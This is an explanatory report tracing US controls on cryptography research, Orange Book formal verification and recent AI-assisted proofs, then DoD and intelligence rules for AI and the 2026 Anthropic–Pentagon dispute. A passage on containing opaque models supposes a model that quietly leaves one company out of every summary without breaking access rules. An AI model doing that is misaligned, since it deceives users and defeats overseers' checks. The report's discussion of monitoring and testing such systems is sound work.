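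The Public Cryptography Study Group recommended a voluntary trial of prepublication review. An author would send a manuscript to both the NSA and a journal, and the NSA would return it promptly, explaining any requested changes as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members and the president's science adviser would choose three. Authors and journals would be free to ignore the outcome.

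Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as support for controls.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone was satisfied with the solution in both cases. This is a low rate for a field whose researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year, and it suggests that most open cryptography did not threaten the agency's work. The figures exclude people who chose another subject because they expected trouble, and papers that authors did not submit.

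The NSA was not fully satisfied with the study group's rules either. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would already be with a journal's reviewers by the time the agency read it. The rules offered no way to stop such a paper if its author wanted to publish.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The agency's fear was realistic, because IBM's researchers had made such a breakthrough by 1974 while designing DES. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), who had helped design the S-boxes, finally explained what the company had kept secret.

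DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round combines part of the message with part of the key using XOR, which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. It then looks up the results in the S-boxes. An attacker who tries to follow one message through this process loses track almost immediately, because every lookup depends on unknown key bits.

Differential cryptanalysis avoids the problem by following the difference between two messages. Suppose the inputs are 1011 and 1000, which differ in their last two places, so their XOR is 0011. XORing each with the secret key bits 0110 gives 1101 and 1110, whose XOR is still 0011. Because the key changes both inputs in the same way, the attacker knows how they differ on entering an S-box without knowing either of them.

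The attacker next has to guess how the outputs will differ. Each S-box takes six bits and returns four, so there are 16 possible output differences. The attacker wants some of these to be much more common than others. In the first S-box of DES, 32 pairs of inputs differ by 110100. Eight of these pairs produce the output difference 0010, so that guess is right a quarter of the time.

A chain of such guesses predicts how the two encrypted messages should differ. The attacker has the target machine encrypt an enormous number of message pairs, looks for the predicted difference, and uses the pairs that show it to work out bits of the key.

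IBM's team could not rule out correct guesses, but it could make a long run of them very unlikely. It chose S-boxes in which no output difference came from more than 8 of the 32 pairs, and arranged the wiring between rounds so that a difference would spread. As a result, an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round have differing inputs. An attacker who must predict 12 rounds therefore needs about 19 correct guesses, each with a probability of at most a quarter. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting them all right is at most about 1 in 275 billion.

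Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began studying differential cryptanalysis in 1988, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990 in an attack on a cipher called FEAL. Biham and Shamir's best attack on DES needed a machine holding the secret key to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. That was fewer than the number of possible keys, but far too many to be practical. Shortly before they published their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Coppersmith revealed that his team had known of the attack in 1974.

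So the critics of DES were wrong about the S-boxes. Coppersmith has a stake in the matter and acknowledges having strong opinions about the cipher, but anyone can compare his published design criteria with the S-boxes, and Biham and Shamir had a strong incentive to find a weakness. The critics had a better case about the key, because the NSA did argue for shortening it.

IBM kept its criteria secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked against many ciphers and reduced the American lead in cryptography. The secrecy protected that lead for about 16 years. In the late 1980s, designers who did not know about the attack were still building ciphers vulnerable to it, such as FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT. If foreign governments used similar ciphers, the NSA may have gained a great deal. There is no public count of the messages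 it read this way, so outsiders cannot judge how large the benefit was.

The harm from keeping differential cryptanalysis secret is easier to see than the benefit. NTT and other civilian designers could not defend against an attack they had never heard of. DES users spent years wondering whether the NSA had sabotaged the cipher, when IBM had actually strengthened it, and neither IBM nor the NSA could clear up the suspicion without revealing the attack. Reviewing American papers would not have kept the attack secret for longer, because the people who rediscovered it worked in Israel, Britain and the Netherlands.

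### The Corson report and Directive 189

By 1982 the argument had spread from cryptography to science in general. Senior officials in the Reagan administration believed that American research was helping the Soviet military, and they called for controls on journal articles and even conversations between scientists. The defence department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by the National Academy of Sciences under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel concluded that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities or open scientific communication.

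Wallerstein, who wrote the panel's account of the cryptography dispute, gave several reasons the voluntary review might not work elsewhere. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another. The NSA used cryptography itself, so it could judge a paper competently, and it rarely found a worrying one. These conditions did not hold in other sciences, and they do not hold in AI today, where researchers publish far more papers than one agency could read.

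The administration did not immediately accept Corson's conclusion. In December 1982, the White House's *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) ordered officials to draft a policy for protecting "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information, which would have created a category between open and secret. On 21 September 1985, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which largely rejected that approach.

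The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) covers fundamental research that the federal government funds at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as work that scientists ordinarily publish, which excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. The products of this research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must classify the work. Agencies should decide whether to classify a project before they award a grant, but they must also review their grants periodically, so a project that starts open may be classified later. They may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

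This last exception is large because the Arms Export Control Act and the Invention Secrecy Act are both statutes. The directive alone would not have protected the speakers whom Meyer warned in 1977, or Davida in 1978. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, soon reported a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum.

Export rules have since provided some of the missing protection. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that the rules for technology with both civilian and military uses exempt fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. Scientists may generally work on this research with citizens of rival countries, but they can lose the exemption if they accept publication restrictions for national security or commercial reasons. A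 clause like the one in Adleman's grant could therefore now cause a university legal problems much more serious than a 60-day wait.

Directive 189 is still in force. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2008 and again in a later memo by Ashton Carter, then an under secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) finds that the directive's principles largely govern federal research policy, and cites a 2024 study in which JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, judged them still valid. The fundamental-research terms of AI Forge, a 2026 joint programme for interpretability, control and robustness, are based on the directive's category of fundamental research.

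However, the National Academies point out that controlled unclassified information, a set of broad categories the government introduced in 2010, has blurred the line around fundamental research. These categories occupy roughly the middle ground that the 1982 order was meant to create and the 1985 directive left out.

The government has also turned its attention from what scientists publish to whom they work with. In its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), the White House describes American research as open, but plans to deny fundamental research funding to high-risk organisations, including listed Chinese military companies. It also wants automated security vetting of proposals and continuous monitoring of some funded projects. These measures don't require an agency to classify any papers, so a scientist may lose funding over a collaborator while remaining free to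 publish every result.

A draft amendment to the 2026 defence bill, which Mayer Brown describes, would have gone further by requiring universities to track certain Pentagon-funded researchers after they left their jobs and report any later work with listed foreign organisations. Congress did not enact it.

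## The Orange Book and the mathematical proof of secure software

While the NSA argued with academic cryptographers, the Pentagon was trying to buy computers that people with different security clearances could share without seeing files above their clearance. In 1983 the defence department published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book after its cover. The book sorted commercial products into classes. A product could reach the top class, A1, only if its maker used mathematical proof to verify its security, a method that probably fewer than 200 specialists had mastered.

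### Why the Air Force wanted proof

Early computers ran one person's program at a time, so an agency could protect its secrets by locking the machine in a vault. In the 1960s ARPA helped pay for time-sharing, which let many people use a computer at once from separate terminals, with all their data in the same memory. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes a 1972 Air Force study, led by consultant James Anderson, which found that no existing system could safely mix users with different clearances. The resulting inefficiency cost the Air Force $100 million a year. "Tiger teams", which tested the government's own systems by attacking them, had always got in, even after expensive repairs.

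Roger Schell, the major who commissioned the study, thought repairs would never be enough, because a failed attack might only mean that the attackers lacked skill. He wanted to put every security decision into one small program, the security kernel. The kernel would check every attempt by another program to open a file, so mistakes elsewhere in the operating system could not expose anything. An early demonstration kernel had only about 1,000 instructions. Schell hoped to prove that a program this small was secure, which required an exact definition of "secure".

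### The Bell-LaPadula rules

David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation worked out the definition in the early 1970s. Every file has a level (unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret), and so does every user and every program running on that user's behalf. Two rules govern access:

- No read up: a program may read a file only if the file's level is no higher than the program's own.
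- No write down: a program that can read file A may write to file B only if B's level is at least as high as A's.

Suppose Ruth has secret clearance and Tom has none. They share a computer that holds secret flight plans and an unclassified canteen menu. The no-read-up rule stops Tom from opening the flight plans. But Tom could write a useful calendar program that secretly copies files, and give it to Ruth. When she runs it, the program has her clearance, so it can read the flight plans. It then tries to copy them into the canteen menu, where Tom could read them. The no-write-down rule blocks this, even if nobody has inspected the program or suspects it.

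Bell and LaPadula also proved that a computer stays secure if it starts in a secure state and makes only changes that obey the rules. An evaluator therefore needs to check each kind of change rather than every state the computer could reach.

Real machines didn't fit the model exactly. A print program has to handle both secret and unclassified documents, so it must break the no-write-down rule, and someone has to show separately that it never mixes them up. Information can also leak through things that the model doesn't treat as files. For example, while one program is reading the canteen menu, the computer stops others from editing it. Ruth's calendar program could therefore open the menu to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0, and Tom could read the signal by trying to edit the menu. Engineers could slow these "covert channels" down, but found it infeasible to remove them all.

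In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary computer, System Z, that responds to any request by moving every file and user to the lowest security level. Any user can then read any file. McLean claimed that Bell and LaPadula's theorem still held for this machine, and specialists disagreed about whether he had refuted their model.

### From class D to class A1

Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official who had run ARPA's computer security research, wanted companies to build secure systems as ordinary products and the government to evaluate them. He suggested basing the evaluators at the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency that had adopted DES. In August 1980, the month the dispute over Leonard Adleman's grant reached the front page, he put this idea to Bobby Inman. Inman pounded his desk and said, "I will never let that happen." The evaluation centre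 went to the NSA, as a separate unit that was supposed to be more open than the rest of the agency.

Steven Lipner, who managed secure systems at the Digital Equipment Corporation (Digital), later wrote a history of the criteria. The last column of the table comes from his figures for 1984 to 1998, which count some products more than once because companies had new versions evaluated.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations |
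|---|---|---|
| D | None | – |
| C1 | Users control who may see their files | 1 |
| C2 | Audit records, and no leftover data in new files | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels, and access rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A machine-assisted proof that the specification fits the model | 4 |

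To earn an A1 rating, a company first wrote its security rules as mathematics, usually following Bell and LaPadula. It then wrote a formal specification, a mathematical description of how the system responds to each request. The company used proof software that the NSA's centre had approved to show that the specification obeyed the rules. Finally, it had to show that the code matched the specification, and the Department of Defense (1985) accepted an informal argument for this step.

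Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, called proving only the specification a "travesty of mathematical proof". A mistake in the code can expose the flight plans however good the specification is. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI thought that proving the specification was perfectly sensible. He argued that a proof about code is worthless if the specification is wrong, and that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, its maker would have released three or four newer versions.

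Early drafts of the Orange Book included a higher class, A2, that required proof of the code itself. The department dropped it because verifying code took too long. In the early 1980s a specialist could verify between two and six lines a day. Digital's security kernel for its VAX computers eventually had almost 50,000 executable statements. At the same rate per statement, and 230 working days a year, one specialist would have needed between 36 and 109 years to verify it.

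### What the requirement did to research

In the 1970s, grants from agencies concerned with secure computing paid for much of SRI's work on formal proof. Certification then tied the field to particular products. The NSA's centre endorsed three sets of proof tools: Gypsy, from the University of Texas, and one each from SRI and the System Development Corporation. Their developers had to convert them to run on Multics, the centre's time-sharing system, just as others were moving to smaller machines. The government also put the endorsed tools under export controls, which restricted who could use them. Walker, who had made proof technology his main research priority, was bitter about the result. "They burned up everybody's energy on the conversions to Multics," he told MacKenzie and Pottinger.

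The requirement also favoured secrecy over other kinds of security. Under the Bell-LaPadula rules Tom cannot read the flight plans, but neither rule stops him from writing false data into them. Banks worried more about someone altering an account than reading it, and they had no system of clearances, so classes B and A offered them little. MITRE had modelled protection against tampering in the early 1970s, but it never became as prominent as secrecy.

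Even the easier classes caused arguments over what the words meant. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) quotes a contributor to the centre's online forum who defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators and companies posted more than 2,500 entries on that forum. Some companies hired staff or contractors to write design documents for the evaluators, but their own programmers did not use these documents.

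A formal specification could also be written after the code it was meant to guide. During an earlier military project, programmers at the System Development Corporation changed the code without updating the design documents, so the mathematicians wrote the formal specification from the code. A proof about such a specification comes too late to guide the design. The company did better with Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, by teaching the programmers formal notation and having the mathematicians check the code. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

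### Why Digital cancelled its VAX kernel

Honeywell's SCOMP, a communications computer, was the first product to reach A1. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 units and never broke even on it. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with B3, and the company gave up the formal work.

Digital conceived its VAX kernel in 1981 and had a working prototype by 1984. Its engineers kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory to prevent tampering. Full trials with outside users began only in late 1989. They went well, and the team expected an A1 rating, but Lipner cancelled the project in 1990 because he thought too few customers would buy it.

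By then the kernel ran on ageing hardware and did not support Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office computers. Customers were also moving from shared machines to workstations. Marvin Schaefer, a contributor to the criteria, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes applied explicitly to standalone computers. Export controls would have obstructed sales even to close NATO allies. The government kept saying that it needed such systems, but agencies often waived the security requirements when buying, and a cheaper, more modern product was usually available.

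The NSA's centre lowered its target to C2. A 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and most large vendors supplied them.

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good and led researchers into "blind alleys". He has an obvious interest in showing that customers did not want A1 systems, but SCOMP's sales support him. He also reports that evaluated products of the late 1990s resisted attack no better than others. This is weak evidence about proof, because hardly any of those products had an A1 rating. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) judged that Multics, despite the weaknesses they had found in it, was still more secure than the systems in use in 2002. Schell was defending his life's work, but the two verdicts are compatible, because the approach may have produced better security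 than buyers were willing to pay for.

### From seL4 to 123 software libraries

Proof of the code itself came in 2009, when researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, proved that the code of a small kernel called seL4 does what its specification describes. According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. That is about two lines of code per person per working day, no faster than the specialists of the early 1980s, although the proof covered much more than the Bell-LaPadula rules.

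DARPA returned to the subject in 2012 with High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which used proof selectively. Research teams rebuilt the software of a small drone and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They verified critical components and used seL4 to isolate the rest. DARPA gave a tiger team of professional attackers access to part of the helicopter's computer system, and they failed to reach the flight controls. As Schell had warned, however, a failed attack does not prove that a system is secure.

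AI has now removed much of the labour of writing such proofs. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs that its model Claude had written about 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came with "fuzz tests", programs that feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can try only some inputs, so the researchers turned each one into a theorem about every input up to a size limit and had Claude prove it. Kleppmann had explained months earlier that a model's mistakes are harmless here because a small, trusted program rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

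The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Because they concern the compiled code that a processor runs, they address Boyer and Moore's complaint about A1. The Russian-language site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed.

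EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the theorems apply only to 239 particular ways of running the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one kind of machine. Within these limits, the program finishes without crashing or misusing memory, but it could still return a wrong answer or send data to the wrong person. Proving more requires a fuller specification, which sometimes exists. For example, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows the published standard. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified". Kleppmann expects that deciding what to prove will become the hard part.

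### Applying the lesson to interpretable AI

If the government gave preference to interpretable AI in its purchases, as a current proposal recommends, several of the Orange Book's problems would probably return. Developers replace AI models within months, so an evaluation as long as Blacker's would certify a model that had already been replaced. A list of approved interpretability methods could tie researchers to the techniques that were current when officials wrote it. Agencies might again waive the requirement whenever a more capable model failed it. And a company could satisfy evaluators with an unfaithful explanation, much as A1 allowed developers to prove a system's specification without proving its code.

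The biggest difference is that "secure" had a formal definition and "interpretable" does not. Bell and LaPadula's rules were incomplete, but two evaluators with the same specification could settle whether it obeyed them. Whether an explanation is good enough depends partly on who needs it and why. The Orange Book's evaluators still argued for years about terms such as "named object", and evaluators of interpretability would have far more room to decide by taste.

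A rule could reduce this problem by requiring developers to predict the results of causal tests on a model's internal parts. Comparing the predictions with the results would give a clear pass or fail, but only for the behaviours tested.

Making proofs easier to produce does not solve the problem either. Programmers write a kernel themselves, so they can keep it small and put all its security decisions in one place. The developers of a language model don't have that control over its internal parts, and they have no specification of what it should do in every case. Claude could write another 180 million lines of proof, but no one knows which theorem would show that a language model is trustworthy.

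One part of the old approach suits AI rather well. The no-write-down rule stopped Tom's calendar program even though nobody understood the program. An agency could likewise take a model that nobody can explain and run it inside ordinary software that limits which files it can open and where it can send the results. The agency could then prove properties of that software. This might protect against leaks better than an explanation of the model would. It would not protect against a model that quietly leaves one company out of every summary, because doing so breaks no access rule.

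## What defence and intelligence agencies require of AI before they use it

The Orange Book listed in detail what computer makers had to prove. The Pentagon's main rule on AI in weapons is far less specific. It calls for technology that "relevant personnel" can explain, but doesn't define who they are or how to check that they can explain it. Intelligence analysts work under separate standards written for human authors, which cause other problems for an AI model. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court after the company refused to allow some military uses, partly because it thought its models were too unreliable for them.

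### Weapons that choose their own targets

The US Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012. The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A missile that homes in on a tank the pilot has picked out is semi-autonomous. A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and could call it off, because the operator has chosen only the type of target and the drone selects the individual tanks.

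The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires most of them to pass two senior reviews, one before full development and one before the armed forces put them to use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon at both reviews. The under secretary for research must also approve it at the first, and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Some weapons are exempt from the reviews, including supervised systems that defend a ship or a base by shooting down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

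Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against such weapons, called the directive an inadequate response to their dangers and cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. This could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or that the exemptions were broad. Either way, there was little public record of the process when the department revised it.

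Before approving a weapon, reviewers have to verify that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it. They also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unexpected, and that someone will watch for changes in its surroundings that could cause failures. The design must let the weapon finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't do so, it has to stop or request an operator's input.

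Nearly all of this concerns what the weapon does, so a developer could in principle satisfy the reviewers without knowing why it works, though that would take a great deal of testing. Suppose the department wanted to be 95 per cent confident that a drone picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts. Even if the drone made no mistakes, the testers would need about 3,000 independent trials, because a drone that errs once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error (0.999 to the power 3,000 is about 0.05). They would need more trials if the drone made a single mistake, or if a software update changed how it picks targets.

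The result also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. An enemy who discovers that the drone attacks anything with a hot engine and a long barrel will put stovepipes on lorries as decoys. Testers who knew which features the drone relied on could have tried such decoys before the enemy did, which is the best practical reason for weapons testers to want interpretability research.

The 1-in-1,000 figure is invented, since the directive sets no acceptable failure rate. The directive tasks the under secretary for research with overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but does not specify those levels.

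### A test for "explainable by relevant personnel"

The 2023 version added a requirement that the technology and data behind a weapon be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Paul Scharre (2023) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes the new wording to deep learning, the method behind modern AI, which took off in the year the original directive was issued. He notes that the wording follows the department's ethical principles for AI.

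The secretary of defence adopted these principles in February 2020. They commit the department to AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" AI has well-defined uses and is tested in those uses throughout its life. "Governable" AI can be switched off if it behaves in unintended ways. The principle closest to interpretability is "traceable", under which relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology and of how developers built it. An engineer could claim to meet this standard by understanding a model's training data and design documents, without knowing why the model mistook a lorry for a tank.

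The directive's glossary doesn't define "explainable", though it defines terms as basic as "operator" and "fielding". The lists of things that senior reviewers must verify don't use the word either. They cover explainability only indirectly, by requiring reviewers to confirm that the weapon is consistent with the AI principles. The lists also require controls that trained operators can readily understand, but operators can understand the controls without knowing how the weapon selects its targets.

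The phrase could still support a measurable test. For a drone that hunts for mobile radar vehicles, the relevant personnel might be the operator, the commander who authorises the mission or the engineer who investigates an accident, and each needs to explain something different. The department could start with operators and decide that an operator who can explain the drone should be able to predict what it will do.

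The test team collects 200 recorded scenes that the operators haven't seen. In half of them the drone chose correctly, and in the other half it either attacked something harmless or missed a radar. With this even split, an operator who understands nothing about the drone and always expects it to choose correctly scores only 50 per cent. The same operator would score 95 per cent if the drone were right in 95 per cent of the scenes.

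One group of operators then trains with the drone's explanations of its past choices. A second group trains for just as long with a plain list of those choices. Both groups then predict whether the drone will attack in the new scenes. The department might require the first group to get at least 85 per cent right and to beat the second group by at least 15 percentage points. Without the comparison, a good score might only show that operators can learn to predict the drone from its past choices, without explanations.

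A further check would establish whether the explanations are true of the drone. If an explanation says that the drone recognised a radar by its antenna, the testers edit the antenna out of the picture and run the drone's software again. It should now ignore the vehicle. They also edit something that the explanation treated as irrelevant, such as the tyre tracks, and the choice should stay the same. The explanations might have to pass both edits in 90 per cent of scenes. (Clumsy editing can confuse the software by itself, so the testers would also need some scenes with equally clumsy edits to empty ground.)

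DARPA's Explainable AI programme had been working on explanations for users since 2017, so the department had research to draw on when it wrote the phrase. The directive tells the under secretary for research and the department's chief AI officer to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for the AI principles, whereas it calls for such requirements directly for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. Its drafters seem to have known how to ask for a measurement but not yet been sure what to measure in AI.

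The directive also leaves out much military AI. It does not apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapons. A language model that helps staff officers plan an attack would normally fall outside it, even if the officers adopt all its suggestions.

### Sources, uncertainty and reasoning in intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies mostly use AI to help people reach and write down judgements. The standards for those judgements date from the failures before the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. Congress then required the agencies to have their reports checked for sound method. The agencies adopted common standards in 2007, and the director of national intelligence reapproved them in 2015 and 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *IC Analytic Standards*.

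The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards*. An analyst must describe how good the sources are, explain how uncertain the main judgements are and why, and keep evidence separate from assumptions. The analyst must also argue clearly and logically, should consider alternatives, and must explain any change from an earlier judgement.

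Some of these requirements are easier for an AI model to meet than they look. The directive assigns ranges to words of probability, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. An agency can check a model's use of these words against what happened, without looking inside the model. If a model labelled 200 events "likely" and 130 of them (65 per cent) happened, its wording was about right. If only 90 (45 per cent) happened, the model was overconfident, and the agency can correct for this or stop using it. The events must be more recent than the model's training data, which might otherwise include the outcomes.

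A model's sources are harder to identify. An analyst who gives a model 40 reports and asks whether a country is preparing a missile test will get an answer that mixes the reports with what the model learned in training, which could include propaganda from that country. The model can cite a report for each statement, and the analyst can check that the report supports it. That is enough for a plain fact, but an overall judgement usually depends on choosing between contradictory reports, and the citations don't show why the model relied on one over another. The analyst could remove the cited report and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model must have had another basis for it that the citation didn't show.

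The requirement to explain changes is also hard to meet with AI. A human analyst who changes a judgement from "unlikely" to "likely" can normally point to new evidence. A model's answer may change because the developer released a new version, even though the evidence is the same, and the analyst's only truthful explanation is then that the software changed.

Human reasoning is opaque too, since people invent tidy reasons for conclusions they reached by instinct. Directive 203 governs the finished report, so an analyst who checks a model's suggestion independently and writes out the evidence can comply without understanding the model. Opacity becomes a bigger problem as agencies rely on models for the judgements themselves, or for more reports than anyone has time to check. They then need other evidence of how the model weighs its sources, which interpretability research could try to provide.

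Joe Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued in 2024 with a more detailed framework, dealt with part of this problem. The framework barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader. Such a warning is useful, but it leaves the judgment of whether to trust the analysis to a reader who knows even less about the model than the analyst did. The framework also barred agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions about nuclear weapons. For other uses with serious consequences, agencies had to assess the risks and test the system in realistic conditions, although their chief AI officers could grant waivers.

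### Faster adoption and less testing

The memorandum lost much of its political backing in January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still treats the weapons directive as existing policy in the summer of 2026, but notes that the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", lacks a clear definition. The 2020 principles are written into the directive, so they apply to weapons as long as it remains in force.

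The department's priorities changed more than its rules. In September 2025 it took "Department of War" as a second name. In January 2026, when it adopted a strategy to bring in AI faster, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. Such language prevents suppliers from adding their own restrictions. The department also proposed cutting its operational test office's budget by two-thirds. Under Directive 3000.09, this office oversees standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for the largest programmes and judges whether autonomous weapons meet the standards.

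None of these changes repealed a requirement. But the requirements are general, so their effect depends on the people who interpret them. With fewer testers available to object, the standard of "sufficient confidence" in a weapon is likely to weaken.

Congress has considered making the rules firmer. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. Systems would have to let operators supervise them, step in and take manual control, and would have to keep records of "target selection data and logic". An inspector can check whether such records exist, but has no comparable way to check whether a system is "explainable". Even so, a record of the logic is only as good as the method used to extract it. The draft would also make the test office, which faced a proposed cut that year, responsible for ensuring that these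 weapons work as expected. The committee also wanted the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging legislators to include such limits in the final bill.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The department began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These prohibitions conflicted with the new "any lawful use" policy. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to drop the prohibitions.

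Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei argued that the best current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and said they might one day prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but the department had not accepted. His objection to mass surveillance concerned civil liberties and would apply even to a model that worked perfectly.

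The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). In early March the department formally adopted the label and gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

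The government's answer was mainly about authority. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes the practical argument that commanders can't be certain how they can use a tool their mission depends on if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

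This is a reasonable worry, especially because people disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) treats the lack of an agreed definition as a critical gap. A commander could believe a planned use was semi-autonomous and then find that Anthropic's lawyers disagreed.

Anthropic's contractual prohibition on autonomous weapons would have stayed in force whatever the department did to its directive, which made it valuable to Anthropic and unacceptable to Hegseth. Under the directive, a weapon that used Claude to select targets would normally need realistic testing and two senior approvals, and this process ought to have stopped the weapon if the model was as unreliable as Amodei believed. But the directive is a policy, and the department can rewrite it or waive the reviews, so a use can be lawful without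 meeting the directive's current testing standard.

Better measurement could have narrowed the disagreement over reliability. Amodei gave no failure rate for Claude in a weapon, and the directive sets no threshold for one. An agreed test would have given both sides something more definite to argue about than the word "reliable", though it would not have settled who gets to decide.

### Two courts, two results

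Anthropic challenged the department in two courts. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the label while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the supply of vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

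On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside a parallel designation. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the government had banned contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and calls the record offered to justify the government's actions "slim".

On 25 September the Washington court reached the opposite decision and upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Ruling under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains, the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. The judges were deciding how far the law lets the department choose its suppliers, not whether Claude is reliable enough for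 a weapon.

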